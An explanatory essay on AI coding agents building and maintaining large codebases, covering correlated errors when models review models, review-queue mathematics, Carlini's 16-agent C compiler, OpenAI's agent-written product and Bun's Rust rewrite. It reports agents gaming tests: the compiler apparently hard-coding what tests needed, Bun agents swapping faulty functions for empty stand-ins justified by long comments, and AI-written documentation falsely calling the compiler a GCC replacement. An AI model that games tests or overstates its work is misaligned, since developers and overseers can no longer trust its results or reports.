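Suppose a model leaves a flaw in 1% of its changes and a reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, five in 5,000 changes are still flawed after review. Now suppose half the model's flaws come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, and the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest. About 27 flawed changes in 5,000 would get through. The reviewer might still catch 90% of flaws in work by other authors, so a test on such work would not reveal the problem.

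There is evidence that models are too lenient when they judge similar models. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the work of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, acknowledges that models from the same family may write and overlook the same security holes.

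But a different reviewer is not always better. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and submitted a final version. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author of the draft | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
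|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it repaired three programs and broke three. Codex improved its own drafts considerably, but when it reviewed Claude's, it repaired three programs and broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so Song could not tell whether the gain came from the differences between the models or from the second model's skill. Song also discarded some records of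 uncertain origin, and planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes on its own.

A good second model is therefore worth having, but its approval is weaker evidence than it appears. Running the code is a more independent check, unless a model with the same misunderstanding wrote the tests.

### When everyone chooses the best model

Each team has good reason to use the most accurate model it can get, even if every other team does the same. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that such choices can leave everyone worse off, even without an unexpected shock. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The usual worry is that a shock will hit all of them at once, as a disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop.

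In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the same list. If the algorithm wrongly ranks an excellent candidate fifth, neither firm hires that person. An independent human evaluator, though less accurate on average, might have noticed the mistake.

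Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm but would make better hires on average if neither used it. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking has no errors for the firms to share.

Later work suggests that the danger is limited. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. They find the loss of independent information the strongest objection, but not decisive in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in another model of hiring and finds no serious risk there.

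Hiring also differs from writing code because two firms can't hire the same person, while two software teams can use the same model without taking anything from each other. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a shared coding model makes codebases worse. It does show that the decision that is best for each team individually may not be best for all of them together, much as Kahn had argued about railway passengers.

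### Crowded review

All these problems are easier to manage if people have time to review properly, and that time can run out suddenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one reviewer can handle μ changes a day on average and λ arrive. The mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ)

Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day. If eight arrive each day, a change takes half a day on average to get through review. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, so a 19% increase in work makes review take four times as long. At 9.9 a day the average is ten days, and at ten or more the queue grows without limit.

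The delay grows so sharply because changes arrive in bunches and the reviewer needs quiet periods to catch up. The reviewer is free a fifth of the time at eight changes a day, but only a twentieth of the time at 9.5.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, reviews vary in length, and every change waits its turn. Real teams can add reviewers or turn changes away, so the delays companies have measured after adopting AI may not closely match the formula's predictions.

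Teams can also review faster. If the reviewer in the example sped up to 12 changes a day, with 9.5 still arriving, the mean time to get through review would fall from two days to less than half a day, and a manager watching the queue would see an improvement. But if the faster pace raised the share of flawed changes that got through from 0.1% to 0.2%, twice as many flaws would enter the codebase each month. Even if repairs rose in proportion to the number of flaws in the codebase, it would eventually hold twice as many as it would have at the slower pace.

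## A C compiler written in 2,000 AI sessions

A team can avoid the review queue by having nobody read the changes. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried this and described the results in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wrote tests for the agents to pass but gave them no feedback on the quality of their code.

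The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000, or about $10 each. They produced about 100,000 lines of code, or about 50 per session. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

### The repository as the only memory

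A short script ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever the last one finished. Every session began in a fresh container, an isolated environment that held nothing from earlier sessions. The agent's standing instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, decide what to do next and keep going until the compiler was perfect.

The agent first copied the shared repository into its container and looked for a task, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. It claimed the task by adding a text file, known as a lock, to a folder of current tasks. An agent working on C's "if" statements might add parse_if_statement.txt. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, which stores the project's history, made the second agent choose another.

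When the agent finished its work, it merged the other agents' latest changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its lock. Changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves. Then the session ended, and anything the agent had worked out but not written down was lost.

No agent directed the others, and they could communicate only through lock files, which showed what each agent was doing at that moment, and notes, which recorded what they had learned for later sessions. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed guides and progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug often left a list of failed fixes. Anthropic had used similar files before. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), an earlier set-up stored its list of planned features in a strict data format because models were less likely to overwrite it than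 ordinary notes.

Carlini also designed the tests for agents that started with no context. The tests printed only a few lines of output, and a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could detect when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered far more of the suite than any one agent did.

The notes that agents use as memory can contain mistakes. A person wrote only one paragraph of the project's front page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, to warn that the documentation may be false and that "None of it has been validated for correctness". Claude wrote the rest, which describes the compiler as a drop-in replacement for GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. Carlini wrote that it wasn't one yet. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) recounts that the page's first example program failed to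 compile on new installations of two common versions of Linux. An agent that believed such a note would start its session with false beliefs about the project.

### When finished tasks broke the whole

Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which automatically tests each new commit, and with stricter rules to keep out commits that broke working code.

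The agents also kept writing functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, much like the online shop's thirty time converters. Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge duplicates, as another team did on a schedule for a million-line product. A second agent criticised the design as an experienced programmer might and restructured the code. Others worked on documentation and speed.

Compiling the Linux kernel caused a different problem. Until then, the agents could easily divide the work because each could pick a different failing test or, later, a different small program to compile. The kernel was one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

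Carlini got past this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of the selected files with GCC and try again, to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Because the agents had different selections, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

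This search missed some faults because certain pairs of files failed together, although either file worked without the other. The kernel that harshanu.space later built had 2,844 C files, which makes about four million pairs, far too many to test one by one. Carlini used delta debugging, which repeatedly splits a failing set and tests the pieces until it finds a minimal combination that still fails.

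This remedy depended on GCC, a finished program that already did the same job correctly. GCC has existed since 1987, and thousands of people have worked on it. Most new software has no such reference, so a team building it might know that the whole program had failed but have no quick way to find out where.

### What the finished compiler could do

By the end, Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of its abilities. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes still often broke something else. Automatic tests can block a harmful change, but an agent still has to find a change that breaks nothing.

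Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with all of its own off. It also needed GCC to compile the code for one phase of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. That code must fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60.

In harshanu.space's test, the compiler translated every C file in the kernel without an error. The build then failed with 40,784 errors at linking, the stage that joins the translated files into one program. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's tools for the last two stages, which may explain why the build succeeded there. The same tester also compiled SQLite, a widely used database. The compiled database gave correct answers but took over two hours to finish a set of queries that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimized GCC. One query took nearly all of that time and ran about 158,000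 times slower than with GCC. The tester blamed a roughly fourfold slowdown at each step, made worse by memory delays. Those causes could explain perhaps a tenfold slowdown, so there was probably another fault.

Chris Lattner, who helped create the compilers that much of the industry uses, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner was impressed that the design was coherent across the whole program, though nothing in it seemed new. He called the result a "competent textbook implementation", like one a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

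Lattner learned most from the compiler's mistakes. The optimizer reread the compiler's nearly finished output as text instead of using the structured form that compilers normally keep for optimization. The parser, which works out the structure of a program, handled errors poorly. Most seriously, the compiler did not seem to read the real system headers, which describe an operating system's standard functions. The agents had apparently written whatever the tests needed directly into the compiler. Lattner concluded that they had optimized for passing tests and that the compiler would not work well far beyond what the tests covered.

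Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), whose author has written several commercial compilers, also found the code surprisingly well organised. But the compiler accepted many programs that C's rules forbid, such as ones that declare the same name twice in one place. It also contained code for a standard optimization that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but its output for a few test programs showed no sign of that optimization. The optimization code would have looked sensible to a reviewer who read only that part, and someone had to run the whole compiler and examine its output to discover that the code did nothing.

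Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools that test compilers with random programs, saw some poor early results and investigated whether such faults ran through the whole design. The compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix each bug that turned up. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 further programs from each tool.

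That is better than Lattner's review might suggest. Regehr pointed out that the agents could have built a compiler so specialised for its tests that nobody could make it handle C more generally. But the result covers only the parts of C that the two tools generate, and Regehr expected more bugs elsewhere.

Codex's summaries show that 10 of the 11 bugs involved the size or sign of whole numbers, and they were spread over several stages of the compiler. This pattern could reflect correlated errors, but C's rules for converting numbers are complicated, and people often get them wrong too.

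### Coherence without a coordinator

The compiler's code is spread over 351 files. Shape of Code calculated that if each file had an independent 99% chance of being correct, there would be a 2.9% chance that all of them were. Testing parts of the code separately, with repeated attempts at each, greatly improves the odds. Even if each file has only a 90% chance of being correct, a group of 11 has a 31% chance of being entirely correct, and 13 attempts at the group give a 99% chance of at least one success. The tests must be good enough to identify the successful attempt, which is why Carlini spent more effort on them than on anything else.

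Lattner's reading of the history suggests why the groups fitted together, which testing them separately doesn't explain. The first major commit set out the basic architecture of the whole compiler, and later sessions filled it in. That architecture was also well represented in the model's training data, since textbooks and existing compilers divide the work in much the same way. Agents could therefore agree on where a new piece belonged without exchanging messages. Sharing a model makes contributors more likely to repeat one another's mistakes, but here it probably also helped keep the code coherent.

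Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had less success with agents that all had the same role. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents that claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. When Cursor replaced the lock with a looser system, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the work went on for long periods without progress. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the tasks, and together they produced more than a million lines of a web browser. The two companies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but Carlini's steady supply of separate failing tests may have partly replaced a planner.

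Parallel agents' work can fail to fit together even when they have good tests. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents based on open models each received one requirement and worked without knowing about the others. Even with the correct tests, their combined work succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 96% for a single agent. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) found that a team of Claude agents finished complex projects faster and more cheaply than agents working in sequence, but its pass rate was lower, at 16.3%. Giving each agent its own files hardly improved on working in sequence, because agents writing at the same time made conflicting assumptions about the data that passed between files. Keeping closely connected files together worked better.

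One critic, quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around problems that stopped all 16 agents. The objection is fair. No agent coordinated the others, but Carlini monitored their combined work and changed their working conditions when it went wrong.

### How quickly the limits moved

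The experiment's limits were partly those of the model it tested, which dated from early 2026. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude 4 models. The first could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Stronger models have since taken on a larger job, replacing the code of Bun, a widely used program. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that set-ups for agents can also go out of date, because they contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and these may stop being true when a better model arrives.

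Costs have also fallen sharply. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a system called Genesis to build another C compiler in 1,019 sessions over 123.4 hours. They paid $44.38 to use a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their compiler had about twice as many lines as Carlini's, but it supported fewer kinds of processor and they did not report compiling Linux with it, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

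Genesis kept Carlini's short sessions and shared repository but added manager agents, which divided the work, wrote down what each part had to provide to the others, and reviewed every change before accepting it. When one agent mistakenly committed 74,107 lines of machine-generated text, its manager removed them three seconds later. Repairs raised the number of random test programs that passed from 61 to 93 out of 100, and all 93 still passed after a later revision. Huang and colleagues ran the system only once for each project and did not compare it with a version without managers, so how much the managers contributed is unknown.

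In a separate test, the same researchers gave DeepSeek agents a compiler that another model, GLM 5.2, had begun. The agents extended it with access to the repository but none of the earlier conversations. Even with managers, Genesis agents building software that draws 3D graphics for web pages broke five working test pages between two versions while repairing 39 failing ones. The agents kept running the same 1,184 pages, so the new failures showed up, and after further repairs every page passed.

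## A million-line product kept in order by cleaning agents

Carlini's agents had a fixed target, the C language, and stopped after two weeks, but most software keeps changing for as long as people use it. At OpenAI, a team led by the engineer Ryan Lopopolo had agents write and maintain a product that kept changing in this way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months.

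Lopopolo banned the team from writing code by hand. Codex wrote everything, including tests and documentation, in a repository that was empty in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimated that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

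The product was a desktop program with an AI agent for office work other than coding. According to a later interview, *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, about 250,000 of its lines were text rather than code, partly because the product's own agents ran on written instructions.

These figures average nearly 700 lines per pull request, compared with about 50 lines per session for the compiler. At the team's average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, seven engineers would add some 16,000 lines every working day, far more than they could read carefully. Human review was optional. The agent that wrote a change checked it, asked other agents to review it and revised it until they had no more objections. Agents often merged their own work.

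By the time of Latent Space's podcast interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, people did most of their review after merging. Lopopolo read a sample of the code to see where the agents were struggling, much as the technical head of a 500-person organisation might. People still decided when to release a new version, and someone had to approve a quick test of the finished program first.

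### How a bad pattern spreads

Lopopolo reports that Codex copied patterns already in the repository, "even uneven or suboptimal ones", and that this inevitably led to drift. The online shop's time conversion could spread from billing to delivery in the same way, and each copy would give the next agent another example to follow.

Copying spreads good patterns too. A simple mathematical model, Pólya's urn, shows how much can depend on luck. Suppose a codebase contains one good example and one bad one, and each new piece of code copies an existing example chosen at random. The share of bad copies eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The bad pattern has a one in ten chance of ending up in more than 90% of places, and the first few copies largely decide the outcome. OpenAI's repository started empty, so its early patterns had no older code to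 outweigh them.

Copied flaws are also harder to control than isolated ones, because the number of new flaws grows with the number already there. If each instance of a bad pattern leads to another every five working days on average, one instance becomes about 2.5 after one week and 38 after four. Cleaning agents have to remove copies faster than other agents make them, and a delay of a few weeks can make a small repair much larger.

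Agents also wrote their own versions of functions that the team already shared. In *Harness Engineering*, a talk in London in April 2026, Lopopolo said that agents sometimes favoured the "local coherence of a package" (one self-contained part of the code) over the shared functions.

### From Fridays to daily cleaning

At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Lopopolo said in the London talk that each engineer also used Fridays to collect the problems that had made pull requests hard to merge that week and look for ways to stop each kind from recurring. Cleaning by hand couldn't keep up because the agents' growing output brought flaws faster, while the engineers' capacity to repair them stayed fixed.

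The team then wrote what it called "golden principles" into the repository. These include using shared functions instead of writing new ones, and checking the format of incoming data instead of guessing it. On a regular schedule, background agents scan the code for departures from these principles and open small pull requests to fix them. Lopopolo writes that most of these requests take people under a minute to review and then merge automatically. The aim is to catch bad patterns within a day instead of letting other agents copy them for weeks.

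Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates. The OpenAI team's cleaning agents follow written rules, and the team later let them learn from people's verdicts too. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), an account of a conversation with Lopopolo at a London conference, reports that a person gives each proposed repair a thumbs up or down. The next run compares these verdicts with records of the agents' sessions and adjusts its standard.

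A minute is long enough to see that a repair follows a rule, but perhaps not to notice that the rule doesn't suit that piece of code. A Latent Space host had a similar worry that a rule which seems right when someone writes it will apply everywhere, including to exceptions nobody considered. Lopopolo answered that the agents' instructions allow them to push back.

Early on, the agent writing a change gave in to every comment from the reviewing agents, and some changes never settled. The team then told reviewers to lean towards merging and to raise only the more serious problems, and it let the writing agent postpone or reject their advice. This kept work moving but left more minor flaws for the cleaning agents to fix later.

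Lopopolo defends this trade by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people have time to check, but concedes that the trade would be irresponsible in a slower project. The argument fits an internal product that a person tests before each release. It would be much weaker for a bank's payment system, where a mistake may cost a lot before anyone corrects it.

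A further weakness is that Codex wrote the code, the reviews, the repairs and most of the tools that checked them. If it misunderstood something consistently, all four could contain the same mistake. Complaints from users and engineers were the main independent source of corrections.

### Controls on the whole codebase

Cleaning removes flaws that agents have already added. The team's other controls address different kinds of accumulation, and the strictest limits harmful interactions between parts of the product. Each area of the product, such as settings, has six layers, from data definitions to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction, and features that every area needs, such as login, enter through a single interface. Automatic checks reject code that breaks these rules.

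Six layers can have 30 one-way dependencies among them, and fixing the direction forbids at least half. It also prevents loops, in which two layers depend on each other and neither is safe to change alone. Before the team had such limits, a designer used Codex to add a feature that ran tasks on a schedule, and the scheduler ended up in the user interface code, as Lopopolo recalled in *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*. The team withdrew the change.

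Lopopolo told the London audience that the project had begun as a single package and become "a mess". By the time of the talk, the team had divided it into 750 packages, a structure more typical of a company with thousands of engineers. Without enforced boundaries, any of the about 280,000 pairs of packages could conflict. Even with boundaries, two packages could use different units, as the Mars orbiter's programs did.

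Custom *linters*, static analysis tools that enforce particular rules, catch mistakes that turn up in many places. Codex wrote these too. They check names, the format of log messages and the length of files, among other things. The team capped files at 350 lines so that agents could read them efficiently. One linter rejects user-facing text that contains straight quotation marks, because they annoyed the team's designer. The error messages explain how to fix the problem, so an agent gets the relevant instruction when it breaks a rule.

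Lopopolo's example in the talk was a network request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting indefinitely. Programmers usually add a limit only to the request that failed. A linter can require one on every request, and agents can then fix all the existing requests that lack one. The check works equally well however many changes are made and takes up no reviewer's time, but it covers only mistakes that somebody has noticed and can define precisely.

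Written instructions accumulate as well. The team first gave its agents one long manual. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so the manual left less room for the task and the code. Important rules got lost among minor ones, and agents couldn't tell which rules were out of date. The team replaced the manual with a file of about 100 lines that points agents to more detailed documents in the repository.

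This short map keeps instructions from crowding out the work, and other controls keep the documents behind it from going stale. Automatic checks confirm that the documents link to one another correctly, and a "doc-gardening" agent looks for descriptions that no longer match the code. The team also made builds fail if an agent updated one document without updating the documents linked to it. These controls address a real danger, since Carlini's agents relied on notes that nobody had checked. However, an agent can still make mistakes when it updates a document.

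Finally, Codex grades each area and layer of the product in a quality document, which also tracks how the gaps change over time. This helps address old flaws that no review of new changes would catch. Code that nobody has touched for a month may fall short because the team has since adopted stricter rules. An agent often reads such code while working on something else, so the team has it note any shortcomings and propose repairs for later. The grades give people a rare view of the whole codebase, but they could improve merely because the code has come to look more like what Codex prefers.

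### What people still knew about the code

In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo admitted to losing track "very often" of the actual state of the code. A teammate once replaced the tool Codex used to operate the program's window, and Lopopolo, who relied on the tool through Codex, didn't find out for about three weeks. Nothing had broken, which Lopopolo took as a good sign. The engineers met for 45 minutes every day to tell one another what had changed.

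People could still notice gaps the agents had missed. A new engineer who had once been a product manager pointed out that the repository had no description of the product's features. Codex compiled one for people to check, and the team used it to set up agents that repeatedly start the program and test its most important features.

That addition partly answers an early objection. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), a commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, pointed out that all the controls in OpenAI's account were meant to keep the code maintainable, and found too little about whether the product did what it should. The account does describe agents that operated the program to reproduce a bug and recorded videos of the repair, but they tested one change at a time. The newer agents test the product as a whole, though Lopopolo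 has given no figures for what they find. Böckeler's fuller article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), treats behaviour as a separate category from maintainability and architecture.

Böckeler also doubted that the method would suit older codebases. Many are so irregular that adding these controls may not be worth the effort, and a team that tried might get more warnings than it could handle. Lopopolo's account partly supports this caution. The team started with no existing code, and for the first month and a half it worked about ten times more slowly than Lopopolo would have alone.

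### How much the account can show

As Böckeler noted, OpenAI has an interest in convincing people that AI can maintain code, because it sells Codex. Lopopolo doesn't report how many bugs or cleaning repairs there were, or compare the codebase with a similar one that agents didn't clean. The account is good evidence that a small team can run a large program this way for five months. It is much weaker evidence that the cleaning agents kept the code in order, because the team also introduced many other controls and the models improved during the same period.

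The speed figures conflict and don't settle the matter either. Tessl reports a rise from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70. Lopopolo's original account gives 3.5 per day, or about 17 per week, which would make the increase fourfold instead of twentyfold.

Independent measurements are scarce. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) examined 246 repositories and 57 publications on the tools and rules that teams build around coding agents. About the only proper measurement it found was a test of one model on 25 tasks with eight set-ups, in which the success rate ranged from 68% to 88%. That is a large difference for single tasks, but the test doesn't show what happens to a codebase after thousands of them.

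Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody on the team knows how well the structure of a fully agent-written codebase will hold up over years. Better models may make drift easier to reverse. In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo said the hardest restructuring work still needed the most human attention. In the later interview on product managers, Lopopolo described one of the hardest restructuring jobs of Lopopolo's career, which would have taken about three weeks by hand. An agent finished it in a 60-hour session with only two prompts after the first.

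A second OpenAI team has since used a similar approach on a commercial product. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that Brian Yang's team built the advertising system for ChatGPT with Codex and no human-written code, using several layers of tests and reviewing pull requests in batches. Yang listed slop as one way the method can fail and advised other teams to adopt it gradually.

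## Bun: a program in wide use replaced by thousands of AI commits

Carlini's compiler and Lopopolo's product both started as empty repositories, so no one depended on them yet. Bun already had more than 22 million downloads a month when AI agents replaced its code in May 2026. Developers use Bun to run, install, package and test JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, and the agents translated it into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the work.

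Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. Anthropic therefore had a strong interest in the rewrite succeeding and in people hearing that it had succeeded.

### Why memory errors prompted a change of language

A program should free each piece of memory it uses exactly once, when nothing needs it any more. If it never frees a piece, it leaks memory, and its memory use slowly grows. If it frees a piece too early or twice, it may crash or become open to attack. JavaScript frees memory automatically, Zig leaves this to the programmer, and Bun constantly passes data between the two. Sumner lists 13 bugs, nearly all of this kind, as a small sample of those fixed in the last version of Bun written in Zig.

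In Zig, programmers write a cleanup instruction at each place that needs one, so avoiding leaks depends on every contributor remembering to do it every time. In Rust, they define the cleanup once for each type of data, and the compiler applies it wherever that data goes out of use. Rust's compiler also rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it. Memory safety depends on the whole program, and Rust's compiler checks much of it on every build, however many people or agents contribute. Sumner had considered enforcing similar rules in Zig through a style guide and code review, but thought compiler errors would work better.

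Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. The plan was for the agents to translate the code mechanically, keeping Bun's design and behaviour and leaving improvements for later.

### Eleven days of translation

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Other agents worked out how long each field in Bun's data structures had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. Agents then translated three files as a trial. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more compared it with the Zig original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections.

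The full run covered 1,448 files. Within about two minutes, agents sharing one copy of the repository began hiding or erasing one another's unsaved work. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible and spread 64 agents over four copies. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and they made 695 commits in the busiest hour.

None of the code worked at first. Once the agents had sorted it into about 100 packages, the compiler reported some 16,000 errors, which they worked through package by package. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Instead of repairing these by hand, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

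Every change had at least two AI reviewers, which saw only the diff and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, Bun handed a data channel to a C library to close, but Rust's automatic cleanup freed the channel's memory before the library had finished with it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake. Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, though, so the reviewers may have missed some of the same things as the writers.

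The last stage was passing Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript, a variety of JavaScript, and so could test the Rust version unchanged. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux alone, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands and merged the rewrite.

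The work took 11 days and 6,778 commits, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $24 per commit. A lower figure of 6,502 leaves out merges. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 276 merges, which equals the difference.

### What passing the suite established

The test suite showed that the new program behaved like the old one in the situations the tests covered. But Sumner undertook the rewrite to get rid of memory errors, and those errors had reached users of the Zig version even though the team ran the same suite on every commit.

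Liu (2026) points out that a program can pass its test suite and still have faults in areas such as error handling, behaviour under stress and the interaction of tasks that run at the same time. Many of the bugs on Sumner's list were in these areas, including a leak that occurred only when a request for memory failed. The suite was therefore least able to check the improvements the team most wanted.

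Rust's compiler could fill much of that gap, but only for code that follows its rules. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler can't check. An AI-generated audit dated a week after the merge (Bun, 2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. About 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, many of them where Bun calls libraries written in C or C++. Anyone can repeat the count with one search command. The estimates are less certain, especially for the smaller groups of blocks.

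The count also leaves out functions that Rust treated as safe but that could still cause memory errors. Fixing these was the audit's first recommendation, but doing so would not lower the count. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one such function, which let ordinary code keep a reference to memory that the program had already returned. The proposed fix, marking the function as unsafe, would raise the count.

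Little had changed by July, when Sumner reported about 13,000 uses of the "unsafe" keyword, the most recent figure available. He expected the number to fall as the team reworked the literal translation into more natural Rust. About 4% of the roughly 780,000 lines were in unsafe blocks.

In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen took the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the rewrite had not delivered the memory safety that was supposed to justify it. The rewrite certainly hadn't delivered complete memory safety. But Zig's compiler didn't guarantee memory safety for any of the old code. In the new code, engineers looking for a memory error can start with the 4% of lines in unsafe blocks. They can't assume the rest is sound, because a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt data that safe code uses later.

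Rust's compiler can't catch some memory errors. At least five of Sumner's 13 bugs occurred when a user's JavaScript ran in the middle of one of Bun's operations and changed something the operation relied on. According to Liu, Sumner has acknowledged that the compiler can't deal with memory problems of this sort.

### Whether the tests were enough evidence

The best-known objection came from Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He also argued that teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, whatever the language, and that Bun's smaller program file came from work the team could have done in Zig. Much of the post is about the breakdown in relations between the two projects, but the question about the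 tests doesn't depend on it.

Whether the code was "unreviewed" depends on who counts as a reviewer. Sumner read a lot of it alongside the Zig original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences. Liu objects that nobody had read all of it. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about a year of full-time work to read a million lines.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) replies that the guide, the trial run and the successive checks were serious engineering rather than typing a prompt and hoping. That answers a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show how the code behaves in situations the tests don't cover.

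A better reply is that a translation only has to match the existing program. If the test suite missed a bug in the Zig code, a faithful translation would usually reproduce it, leaving users no worse off. Kelley's question still applies to bugs the translation introduced, which the suite could catch only where it tested the affected behaviour.

The team did look for faults in other ways after the merge. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a changelog for the week of the merge, lists fixes for 36 security issues that attackers might have been able to reach. By July, Anthropic's security tool had reviewed the code 11 times. The team had also set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual input to make it fail, for every part of Bun that reads code or data files. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed.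 Sumner wrote that the team had been fuzzing other parts of Bun before the rewrite, but Kelley recalled the team saying on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything.

### Faults that passed every test

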